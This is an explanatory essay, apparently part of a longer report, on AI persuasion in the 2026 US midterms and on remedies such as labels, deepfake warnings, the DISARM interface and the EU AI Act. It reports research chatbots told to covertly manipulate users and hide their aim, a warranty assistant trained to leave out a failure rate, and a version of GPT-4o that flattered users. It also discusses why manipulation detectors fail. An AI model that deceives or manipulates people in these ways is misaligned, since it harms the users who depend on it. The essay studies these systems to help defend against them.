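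The increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because the 2024 total must have been around $60,000. TV Technology reported a projection of $11.6 billion for all political advertising in the 2026 cycle, which would make AI ads about 1.6% of the total. Advertising for Republican Senate candidates alone came to $267 million in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

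The number of AI ads did grow during the year, however. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found only 33 by May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early October it had found nearly 170, which had cost $80 million to run (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout, 2026). Campaigns run more ads of every kind as an election approaches, so some of this growth would have happened anyway.

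The Wesleyan Media Project counts an ad as using AI if it carries an AI disclaimer, if news media or the tracking firm AdImpact report that it uses AI, or if the project's staff suspect AI and confirm it. The project then adds up AdImpact's spending estimates for these ads. It says the total is certainly too low because some AI content goes undetected. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

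The count also includes ads that AI only enhanced, so an ad with one generated background shot can be in the same total as an ad with a fabricated speech. The money paid for showing the ads, and there is no reason to think that campaigns trained most of them on voters' reactions. The $187 million therefore measures how widely campaigns used a production tool, rather than how much they spent on anything like the persuasive chatbots in the laboratory.

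### Did it work?

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports heavy Republican losses. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, won his race in Texas. His win is weak evidence about the ads' effect, because nobody knows how he would have done without them.

Tadepalli's argument is more careful. If AI messages were changing many minds, he expects that the side that used them most, the Republicans, would have gained support late in the race. The polls would have missed part of that swing, so the Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

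This makes a large Republican advantage from AI ads unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Polls can be off by several points for many reasons, and an error in the Democrats' favour could hide a half-point effect in the other direction. The final polls would also have already included any voters the ads had won over by then. Most of the spending went on ads, whereas the large laboratory effects came from conversations.

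Some campaigns did try conversations. Tadepalli cites one that used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 exchanges of at least an hour. The laboratory conversations took only around 10 or 15 minutes, so the number of useful conversations per 10,000 voters was probably between 17 and 170.

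Tadepalli argues that these results differ from those of the experiments because persuasion is easier in an experiment. Participants volunteer their attention, while a real canvasser has to keep people from closing the door. Participants also may not hold their beliefs very firmly, and they treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source by default.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that getting attention is harder than persuading someone who is already listening. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 with traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. At those prices, $1 million would persuade between about 13,000 and 21,000 voters with AI, compared with 10,000 without it. That difference would be useful to a campaign, but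 it is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

Saving money may also have been the main attraction of AI advertising. Bonn's *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (2026) describes the new ads as cheaper, and strategists quoted in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* value the time and money the ads save. A campaign benefits from replacing a filmed ad with a cheaper generated one even if the new ad is no more persuasive.

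### Where a large laboratory effect goes

An effect that is large in the laboratory can shrink outside it. In a hypothetical campaign, a candidate's staff want to send a persuasive chatbot to as many of a state's 4 million voters as possible.

- *Reach*: they have working phone numbers for half the voters.
- *Attention*: 1% of the voters they text have a proper conversation.
- *Effect*: each conversation moves the voter's opinion by 10 points out of 100.
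- *Persistence*: 40% of the change is left on election day, a month later.

The effect and its persistence are close to those in the "levers" study. The average change across all the voters in the state is

$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times 10 \times 0.4 = 0.02 \text{ points}$$

This is one five-hundredth of the effect on someone who talks to the chatbot. If one in 25 of the 20,000 people who have talked to it changes their voting intention, as in the American election experiment, and 40% of those changes last, the candidate gains 320 votes. If all 320 came from the opponent, the margin would change by 640. That could decide an extremely close election (George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000), but hardly any other.

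Bocconi University gives a more alarming version of the calculation, in which a five-point swing across millions of voters decides an election. The calculation is correct if the persuader reaches all of those voters and they all pay attention. Changing the assumptions about the hypothetical campaign shows which factor matters most.

| Situation | Reach | Attention | Effect | Persistence | Average change |
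|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts | 50% | 1% | 10 points | 40% | 0.02 points |
| A chatbot twice as persuasive | 50% | 1% | 20 points | 40% | 0.04 points |
| No fading before the election | 50% | 1% | 10 points | 100% | 0.05 points |
| An assistant that people already consult | 50% | 30% | 10 points | 40% | 0.6 points |

A better chatbot barely helps the campaign, because so few people talk to it. The third row has some support, since Linch cites an earlier experiment in which a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs and the reduction lasted at least two months. But even if the effect never faded, the total would still be tiny. Only the change in the last row makes much difference, because there people are already using the system for something else and don't have to be persuaded to talk to it.

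The calculation treats the four factors as independent, which they probably aren't. People who answer political texts may be unusually committed and hard to persuade, or unusually undecided and easy to persuade. The calculation also leaves out repeated contact and anything voters pass on to their friends.

### Is the influence missing or just hard to see?

One reply to the sceptics is that influence of this size would be very hard to find. Imagine an experiment that texts a random group of voters and leaves another group alone, then compares their average opinions. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the usual statistical standards require about

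$$n = 2 \times \left(\frac{2.8 \times 25}{\text{average change}}\right)^2$$

people in each group. (The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level.) For a change of 0.02 points, *n* is about 24 million, six times as many voters as the state has. For a change of 0.6 points it is about 27,000.

Chatbots could work just as well in a campaign as they do in the laboratory and still have no visible effect on an election. A campaign could test its chatbot more easily by waiting for people to reply, giving half of them a chat about an unrelated subject, and comparing the two groups a month later. The expected difference would be 4 points, and about 600 people in each group would be enough to detect it.

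Covert influence is harder to study because the people behind it hide it. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView learned about the Zurich experiment only when the researchers told them after it had ended. Counts of failed operations are weak evidence about undetected ones, although an operation big enough to sway a national election would have to leave many traces.

Linch thinks it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI systems are, partly because published experiments lag behind the newest models. His best guess is that AI is between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include holding attention and building relationships. He gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, but is moderately uncertain.

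Another reply is that campaigns have only just started using AI. Republican strategists told Javaid that they were still learning how to use it and had much left to try. They have a reason to say so after a bad defeat, but they may well be right, since most campaigns used AI to make political ads, which they already made without it.

Attention may not stay as scarce as it was for campaign texts. Tadepalli's argument covers only messages that try to persuade people directly, not AI systems that control what a platform recommends. Those systems, like popular assistants, already have an audience. We can infer very little from the midterm evidence about what would happen if the owner of such a system or assistant wanted its users to vote a certain way.

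## Which limits on deceptive and manipulative systems have been proposed, and do they work?

Researchers and lawmakers have already proposed limits on AI persuasion, though nobody knows whether it has changed an election. One difficulty with such limits is that people welcome some deceptions. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes a bus stop outside the Benrath Senior Center in Düsseldorf that no bus serves. Patients with dementia who set off for home sit there to wait, and after a while someone gently invites them back inside.

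### Deceptions that people accept

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) define benevolent deception as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers had focused on eliminating malicious deception and ignored the benevolent kind.

Pacific Standard gives some of Adar's examples. When an electronic telephone exchange of the 1960s misrouted a call, engineers let it ring at the wrong number instead of playing an error message, and most callers assumed they had misdialled. Researchers have also experimented with rehabilitation robots that under-report how hard a patient is pushing, to help her get past a purely mental limit. The false readings may help the patient recover faster, while hiding the telephone error benefited callers much less and mainly protected the network's reputation. In both cases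 the designer decided what counted as a benefit to the user.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero, Dula and colleagues studied what people think of robot deception. Each of the 498 participants read one of three stories, and each story matched one of Danaher's three kinds of deception.

| Story | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) |
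|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 |
| A robot in a shop complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| A cleaning robot in a holiday home secretly films a guest | −74.6 | 78.3 |

Participants found the comforting lie and the fake soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie. Most of those who justified the lie said it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings. The experiment used only one story for each kind of deception, so we can't tell whether participants were responding to the kind of deception or to its purpose. They would presumably have approved much less of a care robot that lied to sell medicine.

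People may also judge a company less harshly when an AI does the deceiving. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, asked 424 Americans about workers who deceive as part of their job, each described as either a human or an AI. One was a marketing expert who never gives false information but designs offers around the common mistake of thinking a quarter is more than a third. Participants found the deceptions about equally permissible from a human and an AI, but they held whoever benefited about half a point less responsible, on a ten-point scale, when an AI did it. The sample wasn't representative, but the result suggests that a shop could be blamed slightly less for a misleading sales pitch if a chatbot delivers it.

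### Why Tarsney wants a stricter standard for AI

Tarsney wants stricter rules for machines than for people, partly because people haven't learned to discount the ways AI may mislead them and may trust it too much. He says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that they could easily send him past particular billboards. Competing persuaders won't necessarily cancel each other out either, since one political party might get a better system a few months before its rival.

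He also quotes three reasons from a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues: AI systems could probably meet higher standards than people do, restricting a machine's freedom to lie matters less than restricting a person's, and checking machines is cheaper than checking people.

Tarsney's objection to paternalism also applies to many benevolent deceptions, such as a system exaggerating the short-term health benefits of exercise. He adds that such deception is rarely needed where everyone agrees on what is good for people.

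The rehabilitation robot is a difficult case for that argument because everyone wants the patient to recover and the false reading may help. The patient could agree to some false readings in advance, which would leave the choice with her. The bus stop is harder because Tarsney's test depends on what a person would endorse with all the relevant information and time to think. A patient with severe dementia may be unable to use either, so someone else has to decide for her.

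### Two safeguards, applied to the warranty

Tarsney's first proposal, *extreme transparency*, would require anyone who publishes AI-generated content to reveal the exact version of the model, the prompt, and the model's full, unedited output. A QR code could link to all three. He thinks this could be enforced more easily with companies' records of their models' output than with hidden marks in the text, which are hard to fit into a few sentences. Enforcement would be much harder for models that anyone can download and run.

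Tarsney also proposes *defensive systems*, separate AI systems that check AI-generated statements and add missing context. Developers could train one by rewarding comments that move people towards the beliefs they reach after a long investigation. Governments could require such a system, companies could adopt it voluntarily, or a charity could offer it as a browser plug-in. He calls this approach "minimal paternalism" because it attaches a reply that the speaker, and perhaps the listener, didn't ask for, but doesn't ban misleading content.

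In the invented warranty example, transparency works well against a manager who typed "sell as many warranties as you can", because customers could read the instruction. It works badly if the assistant learned from sales to leave out the 2% failure rate. The prompt might then be only "help customers choose a warranty", and the unedited output would be the same misleading message the customer had already seen. The customer would need to know the reward used in training, which Tarsney's list doesn't include. If a human copywriter wrote the message, the rule wouldn't apply.

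Naming the model could still help indirectly. A defensive system that analyzed thousands of the assistant's chats might detect that the failure rate never appears in them. Tarsney also suggests that regulators could make companies test each version of a model and publish the results, as carmakers do with safety tests.

In a single chat, a defensive system could add a note that only 2% of the devices fail, if that figure is public. If the shop keeps its repair records secret, the system might have to rely on customer reviews, which probably overstate the failure rate. A customer who dreads a £300 bill might also buy the warranty regardless of the note.

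Tarsney expects defensive systems to have a natural advantage over deceivers, partly because a liar has to keep a story consistent. Experiments with short conversations give this little support. When Costello and colleagues' chatbots were free to lie, they promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as they debunked them. Corrections worked well in those experiments, but under favourable conditions.

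### Would it be enough to forbid false statements?

Tarsney discusses a narrower standard proposed by Evans and colleagues, under which an AI system should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that current AI systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Inspectors could apply this rule one statement at a time, without studying what customers believe.

The rule gives odd results for the two warranty assistants. The trained one passes because the repair price it quotes is true, even though it omits the failure rate. The one that only answers questions repeats a 20% failure rate from an outdated product sheet, and it might fail if it could have detected that the sheet was out of date.

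Evans and colleagues suggest that if an AI reliably avoids negligent falsehoods, users can uncover misleading omissions by asking it whether they would change their minds after researching the topic for a day, or whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. A truthful assistant would have to tell the warranty customer that she probably would change her mind. Tarsney objects that people can't question an advert, that an unwary user won't think to ask, and that a capable system might discourage the question or find a misleading answer that isn't false. His objections show that the rule isn't sufficient, but it could still help, as the instruction to be accurate did in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

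### Labels that identify a machine

Many proposed rules require only that people know when a machine is involved. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-known policies. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support differed by 0.1 points between the AI-label and unlabelled groups, with a 95% range from about −1.7 to 2.0. Nearly everyone in the labelled groups believed the label.

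The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, and a plainer label might have reduced persuasion more. Some earlier experiments did find that people responded less favorably to arguments labeled as AI-written. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which participants rated such arguments as less persuasive. However, readers can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds because of it.

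In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label in live conversation. Their 1,500 British participants discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and hide that aim. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" card and banner. The label probably made little difference because people already knew what it disclosed. In every group, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one.

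This result doesn't carry over to material whose origin is unclear, such as a video in a social media feed. Labels there may also put honest users at a disadvantage. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who hide their use of AI avoid this loss of trust, at least until someone catches them.

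### Telling people what the machine is trying to do

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. This result is encouraging for Tarsney's proposal to publish prompts, which the experiment tests almost directly.

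It isn't clear which part of the disclosure worked. People may have reacted mainly to the order to conceal the goal, which a campaign could easily leave out of its instructions. Participants who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, so campaigns have a reason to write instructions that look harmless. The experiment also didn't test whether the disclosure left people better informed. The chatbot argued the same way in every group, so the disclosure may have led people to discount its sound arguments as well as its poor ones.

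Less detailed warnings have done worse. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the study closest to the warranty example, tested a shopping chatbot that promoted certain products. It reports that the persuasion rate fell from about 61% to 55.5% when shoppers saw an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels, but this drop could be due to chance. Shoppers already expect shops to promote things, and a "Sponsored" label doesn't indicate what the chatbot has left out.

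Warning labels can make people more critical of an AI system without making them much harder to influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with a flattering AI system. Some saw a label disclosing its tendency to flatter, and others saw one that also described the effects of flattery. Both groups rated the system as less objective than people who saw no label did, but they felt just as understood and cared for, and the labels had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Explaining ELIZA to its users similarly changed some of their opinions about it but left much of their response intact.

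### Does a warning cancel a fake video?

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, studied people who knew that a video was fake. In two of their experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with "impossible to say" at zero. These are the averages from the larger experiment, in which 275 people took part:

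| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording of an actor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfake videos exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

For comparison, a group that watched a version with noise over the incriminating words gave an average of −0.29. The deepfake therefore raised the rating by about 2.4 points without a warning, and by about 0.9 points when viewers had been told that it was fake. The specific warning removed more than 60% of the effect:

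$$\frac{2.14 - 0.62}{2.14 - (-0.29)} \approx 0.63$$

Most participants still relied on the content of the fake video, including some who believed the warning.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the task may have contributed to their result. Carter is a fictional official, and someone who hears that he has "confessed" may guess that he is guilty in the story, whereas a voter who sees a flagged video of a real politician knows other things about him. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also found only a modest effect of warnings, although in one experiment they worked better when the person in the video had been presented as highly credible.

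A general reminder that deepfakes exist also lowered belief in a real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49 (right-hand column of the table). Such reminders could help guilty politicians dismiss real recordings as fakes. The reminder reduced belief in the deepfake about as much as the specific warning did, so a platform that measured only belief in fakes would see no reason to avoid it.

### Friction and live warnings

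*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents DISARM, an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics as they appear, which a warning before the conversation can't do. It adds a little friction, deliberately interrupting users so that they stop and look. After the chatbot's third reply, a compulsory notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explains the interface. Small tags then mark suspect replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tag highlights the relevant words, names the tactic and describes the hidden aim it may serve.

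The researchers chose this unobtrusive design after watching 12 people use an early version. Those users read the tags but mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat, and several didn't want repeated interruptions.

In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. The chatbot secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief, for instance by nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Belief in the harmful claim rose by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller increase.

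Participants didn't have to argue with the chatbot to benefit. About 40% of the messages from people using DISARM showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Those who more often went along with the chatbot tended to move further towards its aim, but they may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

The result is a good estimate of what a perfect detector could do, because the chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply and DISARM's interface simply read the plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. A real manipulator won't provide its plan, and a trained system may not have one. The warranty assistant's reply would be especially hard to tag, because the interface highlights words and the problem is a number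 the reply leaves out.

The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot, so it doesn't show how much harm false alarms would do. Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and that 5% of all replies are manipulative. The share of its warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

Two warnings in three would be wrong, and users might learn to ignore them all or to distrust good advice. Smith and colleagues also worry that people might feel safe continuing to talk to a manipulative system because the tool monitors it. They suggest that in serious cases an interface should help the user leave the conversation.

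### What EU law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits selling or using an AI system when four conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
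3. They take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

The words "or the effect" mean that a company can't escape just by denying that it wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. "Purposefully" is harder to apply to an assistant that learned from sales figures to leave something out, because it is hard to attribute intentions to a machine.

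The fourth condition would probably exempt the warranty assistant anyway. A customer who pays £60 to cover an expected repair bill of £6 loses £54 on average, which is hardly significant. A million such customers would lose £54 million between them, but a test that looks at each customer separately would find no significant harm. Similarly, a popular assistant that moved every user's opinion by half a point might change a close election without noticeably harming any one of them. The Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue for adding the losses together, but the text doesn't explain how.

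Without the threshold, the ban could cover much ordinary advertising, and the Act's preamble says the ban isn't meant to apply to advertising that is otherwise legal. Other laws cover some of what the ban leaves out. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits traders from omitting material information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, even if the omission causes no significant harm. A regulator could plausibly use the directive against the warranty shop, but it doesn't cover political persuasion.

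The AI Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four levels of precaution for this exempt research, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The scheme, which is still only a proposal, would set the level according to what the research could make possible, regardless of the researchers' intent. The worst score on any of five measures, including the severity of possible harm and the number of people affected, would determine the level. At the top two levels, researchers who develop a deceptive technique would also have to develop ways to detect it.

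### What EU law requires people to disclose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr give 2 August 2026 as the date when Article 50 of the Act began to apply. It contains several transparency duties:

- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide generators of text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
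- Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for obvious satire and art.
- Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of AI generators already on the market several more months to add the required machine-readable marks.

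The chatbot rule requires the kind of label that made no measurable difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Companies don't have to disclose a chatbot's purpose, its prompt or the reward used to train it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which doesn't cover chatbots but requires an advert to name its sponsor and, when it targets people using personal data, to explain how. They also want authorities to be able to audit statements of purpose, since a company that would mislead voters might also mislead them about its aims.

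The rule that deepfakes must be labelled has better support, because a specific warning removed much of the fake confession's effect. But a fraudster who imitates a finance director on a video call will not add a label, so the people most likely to obey the rule are those who never meant to fool anyone.

### What the developers' own rules cover

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and so probably cause severe harm. It takes scale into account, unlike a test that looks at one customer at a time. The threshold is also very high, and the nine studies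 by Akbulut and colleagues show how much work it takes just to measure whether a model is near it.

OpenAI included persuasion as one of four tracked risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but removed it in April 2025. It said it would address the risk in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

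Restrictions on customers can stop a campaign from building a persuasive chatbot with OpenAI's models, but they don't address what the company's own training might produce. Later that month, OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Most of the individual replies were probably harmless, and no customer had misused the model. OpenAI later promised to let its testers' concerns block a release, which is better suited to that kind of problem but depends on the company being willing to delay a product that users like.
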